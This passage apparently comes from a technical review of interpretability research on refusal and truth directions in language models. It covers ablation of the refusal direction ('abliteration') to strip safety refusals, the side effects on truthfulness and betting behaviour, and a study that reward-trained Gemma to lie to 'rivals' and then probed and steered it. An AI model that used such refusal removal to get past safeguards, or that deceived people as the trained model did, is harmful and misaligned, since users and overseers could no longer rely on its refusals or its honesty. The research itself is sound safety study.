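Suppose a model with the activations above labels a statement "True" when the first entry exceeds 0.5. After ablation of t_G, the first entry is always 0, so the model always answers "False" and is right on half of a balanced set. Judged by its answers, it can no longer tell true from false, but its activations still separate true statements from false ones within each polarity. Ablating t_P instead changes none of the answers, although no linear probe can now recover whether the un-negated claim is true. Testing the model's answers therefore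 shows only whether the ablation changed the part of the activation that the answers depend on.

The same reasoning explains how ablating one direction can stop refusals while much of the related structure remains. In the toy model from the cone section, ablating b₁ lowered the total below the threshold and stopped the refusal, but it left the component along b₂ unchanged.

A model refuses when some quantity crosses a threshold, so ablation can stop refusal by pushing that quantity below the threshold, without removing every trace of the underlying information. Two results show that a good deal remains in real models. Wollschläger and colleagues found further independent directions that control refusal, and Gemma 2 9B still refused many incomplete or unanswerable requests after Joad and colleagues ablated a safety direction.

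The model may also still recognise harm when it no longer refuses. Chua and colleagues hypothesise that this recognition can persist while the model writes a reply it would normally have refused to write, so they computed harm and refusal directions from tokens of the reply as well as the prompt. If they are right, ablating a refusal direction stops the recognition of harm from leading to a refusal but does not remove the recognition itself.

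*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which studies how models respond to encoded prompts, points out that the right repair depends on why a model complies with a harmful request. If the representation of harm is intact but later layers don't use it, the repair belongs in those layers. If the representation has degraded, the model needs more or better safety data. Refusal rates look the same in both cases, and the paper withdrew its attempt to tell them apart with a probe because the evidence for the probe was only correlational.

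A convincing test of whether ablation deletes information would involve training new probes afterward, including nonlinear ones, separately for each kind of prompt and at several later layers. It would also involve asking the model another question that depends on the same information, as Zhao and colleagues did when they asked whether a request could cause harm. If neither the probes nor the question recovered the information, deletion would be a reasonable conclusion, though a better probe could still overturn it.

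### What ablating the refusal direction does to TruthfulQA

Ablation can also change behaviour that the researcher didn't intend to change. In the best-documented case, ablating the refusal direction lowers models' scores on TruthfulQA, a truthfulness benchmark based on common misconceptions.

Arditi and colleagues found the drop in TruthfulQA scores in all 13 of their models. It ranged from 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points and averaged 3.2. On five other tests, covering school science, exam questions, mathematics and common sense, the average loss was less than 1 point and usually within the noise. The main exceptions were Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Yi 34B, which had smaller losses on two tests. Some of the TruthfulQA drops are small enough to be noise individually, but a drop in every model is hard to explain as noise.

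Wollschläger and colleagues repeated the measurement on seven models and compared the difference in means with their optimised direction. The version of TruthfulQA they used has several true and false answers for each question, and the score is the share of probability the model gives to the true ones.

| Model | Before ablation | Difference in means ablated | Optimised direction ablated | Reduction in the loss |
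|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 | 45% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 | 47% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 | 31% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 | 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 | 61% |

The optimised direction shrinks the loss by 40% on average, with a range of 10% to 61%. Llama 3 8B, which is in both studies, lost 4.1 points here and 3.4 in the earlier one. These results are close, given that only Wollschläger and colleagues put the questions in the model's chat format.

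The losses on other tests were again much smaller. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the difference in means lowered the TruthfulQA score by 8.3 points and the school mathematics score by 0.1, while the scores on general exam questions and school science rose slightly. The largest loss on any of these other tests in any of the seven models was 2.6 points, so general damage can't explain the TruthfulQA result.

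### Shared directions or sensitive questions

The refusal direction may overlap with the model's representation of truth, so that ablating the direction removes part of that representation. Alternatively, TruthfulQA may contain questions close to the topics that models refuse, and ablation may change how the model handles those topics without affecting its representation of truth in general.

Arditi and colleagues favour the explanation that TruthfulQA scores drop because the model loses its safety behaviour. They note that the benchmark has categories for misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, where a model with safety training would understandably respond differently from one without it. For example, when asked why the government lies about "the truth" that UFOs are alien ships, Llama 3 8B normally replies that there is no such evidence. With the refusal direction ablated, it calls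 this "the eternal question" and suggests reasons governments might want to hide the truth, such as fear of panic. Arditi and colleagues also cite Yang and colleagues, who in 2023 found a similar drop after removing refusals by further training. That method doesn't ablate a direction, so the drop may come from losing the safety behaviour itself.

The scores on the other tests also support this reading. A model that had lost part of its ability to tell true from false should also do worse on school science and exam questions, and these models mostly did not. The support is limited because the wrong options in those tests are usually not popular beliefs, and TruthfulQA may be more sensitive to a small loss of this ability.

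The overlap reading also requires the refusal direction to be closely aligned with t_G. By the formula above, ablating a refusal direction with a cosine of 0.3 to t_G would leave 95% of t_G. In the running example, that would lower the AUROC of a general truth probe only from 0.92 to 0.91. Removing half of t_G would require a cosine of 0.87.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that the truth and refusal directions are so close. The paper computes both directions in base models and in the chat models trained from them, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The truth direction was nearly the same before and after chat training, and the base model's truth direction still worked for steering the chat model. The refusal direction changed, and the base model's refusal direction had limited effect in the chat model. If the two directions were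 largely the same, training should not change one so much more than the other. They could still partly overlap, and that overlap could arise as the refusal direction forms during chat training.

The comparison between the two refusal directions is some evidence for an overlap with truth. Ablating the optimised direction stops refusals about as well as ablating the difference in means, but lowers TruthfulQA scores less. Ablating the difference in means must therefore affect more than is needed to stop refusals, and the extra effect could be on truth. But the search for the optimised direction also penalised changes in the model's replies to harmless instructions, so that direction may have less effect on borderline questions, which would fit the other reading.

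The most direct check would be to ablate the refusal direction and test the model on affirmative and negated statements about neutral subjects, such as cities and chemical elements. The test would measure how far apart true and false statements remain along t_G and how accurately the model labels them. If the directions overlap, the separation should shrink even though the statements aren't sensitive. If the questions are the cause, the separation should stay the same. Ablating random directions from the same layer would show how much change to expect by chance.

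A breakdown of the TruthfulQA loss by category could also provide evidence. A loss confined to conspiracies and stereotypes would support the explanation based on sensitive questions, while a similar loss on proverbs and weather would count against it. Neither Arditi and colleagues nor Wollschläger and colleagues give this breakdown in their results tables.

### Side effects far from refusal

Two other studies found changes in tasks that have little to do with refusal, so sensitive questions probably don't explain every side effect.

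*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four models that reason in text before they answer. Ablating a refusal direction generally lowered their scores on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and difficult reasoning puzzles. The paper suggests that the direction is partly entangled with general ability. The direction came from tokens in the models' reasoning, and reasoning about a harmful request probably differs from reasoning about a harmless one in more ways than whether it leads to refusal. The difference in means would capture those other differences too, so ablating it would disturb them.

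*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compares two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B, with publicly shared versions from which the refusal direction has been permanently removed, an edit informally called "abliteration". The models read analysts' briefings and bet on whether each of 60 Warsaw-listed shares would rise or fall over the next week. The task covered 18 weeks and produced 21,600 decisions. The unmodified models never refused, so abliteration had no refusals to remove.

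The modified models bet on a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. Fafuła had specified this test in advance. After the run, he also decided to count certain words in the short criticisms that the models had to write of their own decisions. Uncertainty words such as "risk" and "doubt" fell from 3.68 to 2.73 per 100 words in Gemma and from 3.46 to 1.29 in Qwen, while words of concession, such as "although", became more common. Stated confidence went down slightly in Gemma and up in Qwen, so the models didn't simply become bolder.

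Fafuła's result suggests another explanation for TruthfulQA. The correct answers to many of its questions are cautious or reject the premise, and refusals also tend to be cautious and unaccommodating. If the refusal direction encodes some of this manner, ablating it would make a model more likely to agree with a popular belief, even with its representation of truth intact. One could test this by comparing questions whose correct answers contradict the premise with questions on similar topics whose correct answers do not.

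The study didn't test either model with a random direction removed, so it can't show that the shift in tone is specific to the refusal direction. Removing any direction of similar importance might have the same effect on a task where the evidence barely favors either answer. The person who made the modified versions may also have changed more than one direction. Fafuła did check that the prompts reached both versions in identical form, and repeated one set of runs where they had not.

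## Adding a direction: what steering can and cannot change

Steering adds the same vector to every activation, so true and false statements stay exactly as far apart at the steered layer, whereas ablation can erase the difference between them. Steering does move them relative to whatever the later layers respond to, so a shift that helps with one kind of statement can do harm with another.

### Steering in the truth plane

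In the running example, true negated statements average (1, −1.5) and false ones average (−1, 1.5). The true side therefore lies in the direction of t_N = (1, −1.5), which has length 1.80. Adding t_A = (1, 1.5), the vector found from affirmative statements, changes an activation's component along t_N by

(t_A·t_N) / (length of t_N) = (1 × 1 − 1.5 × 1.5) / 1.80 = −0.69

The false statement "Paris is not in France" therefore moves 0.69 further towards the false side. Adding t_G = (1, 0) moves it 1/1.80, or 0.55, towards the true side. The table gives the same calculation for all four vectors. A positive number means a move towards the true statements of the same polarity, which are 3.61 away.

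| Vector added | False affirmative statement | False negated statement |
|---|---|---|
| t_A | +1.80 | −0.69 |
| t_N | −0.69 | +1.80 |
| t_G | +0.55 | +0.55 |
| t_P | +1.25 | −1.25 |

A researcher who used only affirmative statements would find t_A and see it work more than three times as well as t_G. On negated statements, however, t_A pushes in the wrong direction, and a larger multiplier makes this worse. Only t_G pushes in the right direction for both affirmative and negated statements, but its effect on each is weak.

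If the added vector has length 1, the shift equals the cosine between that vector and the true-minus-false difference for that kind of statement. This cosine can change from layer to layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, t_A and t_N go from opposed to aligned, so steering along t_A should harm negated statements at layer 7, have no effect on them at layer 12, and help them at later layers.

Even adding t_G doesn't turn a false negated statement into a typical true negated one. Adding 2t_G moves "Paris is not in France" from (−1, 1.5) to (1, 1.5), the average for true affirmative statements. The second entry still has the value for Paris being in France, while a true negated statement would have −1.5 there.

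This assumes that later layers classify a negated statement by its position along the line between the averages for true and false negated statements. If they used only the first entry, t_A and t_G would work equally well, because each adds 1 to that entry. Repeating Marks and Tegmark's steering experiment on negated translations would test this assumption.

### A general direction that makes answers slightly worse

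Ying and colleagues compared general and specific truth directions on a harder task, in which the model has to recall a fact. They used Llama 3.1 8B and 1,024 questions from the verified version of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They paired each correct answer with the answer to another question of the same type, such as a different person's name, and measured

margin = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

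This is a good design because every wrong answer is the right answer to some other question. A vector that only made certain names more likely would help on one question and hurt on another, so its effects should roughly cancel out.

The team tested 14 directions for particular kinds of truth and one general direction, adding each at layer 15 with a multiplier of −2. The multiplier is negative presumably because their probes give falsehoods the higher scores. The specific directions raised the margin by 0.05 on average, and the general one lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, changing the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one by about 5% and 7%. In the tenth of questions where the model was most confident, the changes were +0.10 and −0.11.

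The effective specific directions made the wrong answer less likely and left the correct answer about as likely as before. The general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction is a blend of specific ones. A probe can detect such a blend, but the model may use only the components, which would make general directions good for monitoring and poor for steering. They also suggest a simpler explanation, that SimpleQA suits the specific directions because most of those come from factual statements, whereas the general direction also has to cover sycophantic lies.

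The plainer explanation seems more likely. The direction for sycophancy lowered the margin even more than the general direction did, as expected if the sycophancy component caused the drop. In the truth plane, a general direction gives a weaker push than a specific one but never pushes the wrong way, so generality alone doesn't explain a negative effect. The comparison is also between an average over 14 directions and a single one, and the team describes no test with random directions, which matters for effects of this size. It would help to repeat the experiment on questions where a user suggests a wrong answer, because the general direction should beat the factual ones there.

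### The best probe is a weak lever

The choice of training data is one reason why a good truth probe may steer badly. Another is that reading and steering favour different directions even on the same data. Sadeghi and Becker measured this along their family of directions:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ δ

Here δ is the difference in means, Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, I is the identity matrix, and λ controls how much the covariance affects the result. With λ = 0 the formula gives the best linear probe, and as λ grows it approaches the difference in means.

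For the toy data from the beginning, with entries s + u + v and v, w_λ ∝ (1 + λ, −1). The table shows three members of this family. The last column shows how much the first entry, the only one that depends on the label, rises when we add a vector of length 1.

| λ | Direction | AUROC as a probe | Rise in the first entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | (2.5, −1) | 0.89 | 0.93 |
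| Very large | (1, 0) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness using TruthfulQA answers and sentiment using Yelp reviews in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. For truthfulness, they measured the steering effect as the change in the margin between the true answer and the most likely false one. They compared all directions at an equal level of side effects on neutral sentences.

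Probes worked best when λ was about equal to the average variance of one entry, reaching an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. Steering worked best with λ at least ten times larger. For truthfulness, steering with the best probing direction moved the margin only 21% to 64% as far as steering with the difference in means. The cosine between the two directions was 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit on side effects let the researchers steer only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard to compensate. When they repeated the comparison at ten depths, steering worked better with directions closer to the difference in means in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

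The size of the gap varies much more than its sign. In the main sentiment experiment, the probe-like direction steered 76% to 100% as strongly as the difference in means, but only 22% to 54% as strongly when the probe and the steering used the same text. For truthfulness in Gemma, dropping an instruction from the prompt cut the effect of the difference in means from 0.56 to 0.19, and the probe-like direction then had a 30% larger effect. The researchers also derived the truthfulness directions from TruthfulQA, the benchmark they tested them on, so part of the effect may be specific to it.

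This gap could explain some of the apparent difference in how well refusal and truth respond to steering. Arditi and colleagues chose their refusal direction, a difference in means, from many candidates for its effect on behaviour, whereas many truth directions are probes chosen for how well they classify.

### Perfectly readable, barely steerable

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) provides the most extreme case of the gap. It uses a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an "ally" and the opposite to a "rival". Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to every rival. In a second version of the game, Jayabahu instead instructed the same base model to deceive rivals.

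In ally conversations, the true bit is also the answer the model should give, so a probe trained only on these could be tracking either. At the final layer of the reward-trained model, that probe's AUROC on rival conversations was 0.006, an almost complete reversal. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000. Jayabahu compares this with Bürger and colleagues' work, where affirmative statements correspond to allies and negated statements to rivals, and the remedy is also to train on both.

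He then added the direction from the mixed training data at the last prompt token, at layer 32 of 42. Doses of up to 8.6% of the activation's typical length had no consistent effect on either version of Gemma. The reward-trained version never told a rival the truth, and the instructed version did so on 21% to 23% of trials at every dose. Because both are versions of the same model, these null results are weaker evidence than two independent ones would be.

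At much larger doses, up to about 1.4 times the activation's length, the two directions had different effects. In the reward-trained version, the mixed direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In the instructed version, when the bit was 1, it moved the share of truthful answers only between 37% and 52%. The direction from ally conversations, which is useless as a truth probe on rivals, moved that share between 16% and 93%.

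One plausible reason is that the ally-only direction partly represents the answer the model is about to give, so pushing along it changes the answer. The bit itself appears in the prompt, and the mixed probe, though accurate, may be reading a leftover copy that the later layers no longer use. The results at different doses support this explanation. If the model worked out its lie from the representation that Jayabahu was pushing, pushing it towards 1 should make the model tell a rival "0". In the instructed version, over most of the range, it made the model say "1" more often. So even the mixed direction seems to act weakly on the answer rather than on the fact the lie depends on.

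The effect of steering also depends on the layer. At layers 8 and 16, the two directions are nearly identical and have similar effects. At layer 24, a strong enough push along either one completely determines the answer, and at layer 40 neither has much effect.

Another reason not to treat this as steering for honesty is that the vector pushes towards "the bit is 1" on every trial, which makes the answer truthful if the bit is 1 and false if it is 0. Pushing along the ally-only direction had these opposite effects in a variant where the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers. An honesty vector would have to represent whether the answer matches the fact, and neither of Jayabahu's directions does.

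### A few points of accuracy

Cho and colleagues did change how often models answer correctly. They scaled the weights of a correctness probe to length 1 and added them at every token of layer 20 while Qwen2 7B answered 617 held-out TruthfulQA questions. The error rate was 56% without steering, 61% with a multiplier of −5, and 52% with +5, a swing of 9.1 percentage points between the two multipliers. The swing was −0.8 points for random directions and −0.3 for directions orthogonal to the probe. Across six models, the probe direction produced swings of 2.8 to 10.0 points.

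About half of the 9.1 points comes from making the model worse, so steering for more truthful answers would gain 4 or 5 points. With 617 questions, the standard error of a single error rate is 2 points, though comparing the same questions with and without steering reduces the noise. The controls and the similar results in other models make it unlikely that the whole effect is due to chance.

Cho and colleagues note that this result doesn't limit the number of dimensions, so they base their estimate of at most five on swapping parts of activations between examples. Steering shows only that one direction at one layer affects the output, which would be true whether the mechanism had one dimension or eight.

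These results are compatible with Kazei's failure to steer correctness in a smaller Qwen model. Lowering the error rate from 56% to 52% means correcting about one wrong answer in 14, net of any new mistakes. Kazei steered 30 wrong answers, so an effect of the same size would have fixed about two of them, too few to distinguish from noise.

They also fit Sadeghi and Becker's finding, since a probe that steers less well than the difference in means can still steer. The different outcome measures explain much of the contrast with Jayabahu. Any steering can change the margin between two log probabilities, but the answer changes only if the margin crosses zero. If steering adds 0.5 to the margin, a question that starts at −0.3 flips and one that starts at −5 does not. TruthfulQA probably has many questions where a popular misconception and the truth are nearly tied, while a model that has learned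 to lie to every rival probably favors the lie by a wide margin.

### Several dimensions or a poor search

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that when a single vector steers a concept badly, a good vector often exists, but the researcher has not found the right layer and strength for it. If so, the concept may not have more than one dimension. Many evaluations use the same layer for every concept, which will make some concepts look unsteerable.

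The team searched for the layer and strength that worked best for steering each concept. For each concept, they combined five pairs of contrasting prompts with 100 questions to get 500 activation differences, then averaged these into one vector per layer. In each trial, they steered at one layer with one strength, and a language model scored the result. They allowed 50 trials per search and counted how many it took to get within 5% of the best score found. Steering worked across a wide range of settings for some concepts, but only in a narrow range for others.

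Much of the wasted effort went on unpromising layers. The team could predict which layers were promising from the average cosine similarity between the 500 differences at the last token of the prompt. Searching only the 15 layers with the highest averages cut the number of trials by 39.8% on average across three model families.

Poor tuning doesn't explain all of the difficulty, though. The team defines a concept's granularity as how much its difference vectors change direction across contexts. Concepts with higher granularity took longer to tune (a correlation of 0.44) and reached lower best scores (−0.46). The lower scores are the better evidence that something besides tuning is wrong. Still, each correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, and the best score in 50 trials may fall short of the best possible. Both correlations are for single vectors, so they don't show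 that adding a second would help.

Truth is an example of a concept whose direction depends on context, in this case on whether the statement is negated. In the four-point example, the differences for affirmative statements all point along t_A and those for negated statements along t_N. In an equal mixture, about half of all pairs of differences have a cosine of 1 and the other half −0.385, for an average of 0.31. Averaging the differences gives t_G, which moves each kind of statement 0.55 towards the truth, compared with 1.80 for that kind's own vector. An average cosine of 0.31 could also come from one direction plus a lot of noise, so it helps to compare contexts separately.

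When steering with one vector fails, it can be hard to tell whether the vector was poorly tuned or one dimension isn't enough. At a layer where t_A and t_N point partly opposite ways, no positive multiplier makes t_A help negated statements, so a researcher who tuned only the strength would conclude that one vector isn't enough. A researcher who also tried later layers might find one where t_A and t_N are aligned and a single vector works. But a layer can also be too late, as Jayabahu's layer 40 was.

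A fair test would therefore search over layers and strengths, both for the pooled vector and for a separate vector for each kind of statement. If the separate vectors work well on their own kinds and the pooled vector fails at every layer and strength, the concept needs more than one direction. None of the truthfulness experiments above ran this test. Ying and colleagues report results at one layer, and Cho and colleagues steered at the layer where their probe worked best, which may not be the best layer for steering.

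### Controlling refusal and controlling truthfulness

Refusal steering works as a single control, but a strong push makes a model refuse harmless requests too. Truthfulness steering, by contrast, has little effect unless the task reduces to a yes/no verdict, as in Yu and colleagues' cone experiments, or the correct answer is already close to being the model's top choice.

Abstaining falls between the two, since "I don't know" is a stock reply but also the honest one when the model would otherwise guess. Sadeghi and Becker tested this on 4,000 PopQA questions, which ask for facts about people, places and works. They took the mean activation for questions the model never answered correctly in six attempts, subtracted the mean for questions it answered correctly at least once, and steered each model along the difference. The table shows the change in how often the models abstained, in percentage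 points. An uncertain error is a wrong answer that the model repeated in at most two of five further attempts, and a confident error is one it repeated in at least four.

| Original answer | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain error | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Uncertain error, random direction | +7 | +9 | +1 |
| Confident error | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Correct | +7 | +3 | +1 |

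Steering stopped many of the guesses but prevented few of the confident errors, which are the ones a user is least likely to catch. It also rarely corrected wrong answers, even on questions where one of the model's other attempts had been correct. It corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these in the three models, compared with 6%, 6% and 9% for a random direction. There were only 33 to 71 such questions per model, so the figures are rough, but they are no evidence that the vector retrieves the missing fact.

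Because addition pushes every prompt the same way, both kinds of control need a way to decide when to push. Sadeghi and Becker tried steering only the questions that a probe flagged as unlikely to get a correct answer. In Qwen, this kept 84% of the extra abstentions on uncertain errors and lost only 29% as many correct answers as steering every question did. In Llama, it kept 65% of the extra abstentions and lost 33% as many correct answers. In Gemma, it kept 95% and lost 80% as many, though only four or five answers were lost. A simpler method, flagging questions by how uncertain the model is about the first token of its answer, did better in Llama, where it kept 90% of the extra abstentions and lost 46% as many correct answers, but worse in Qwen. The probe therefore has no consistent advantage over the simpler method.
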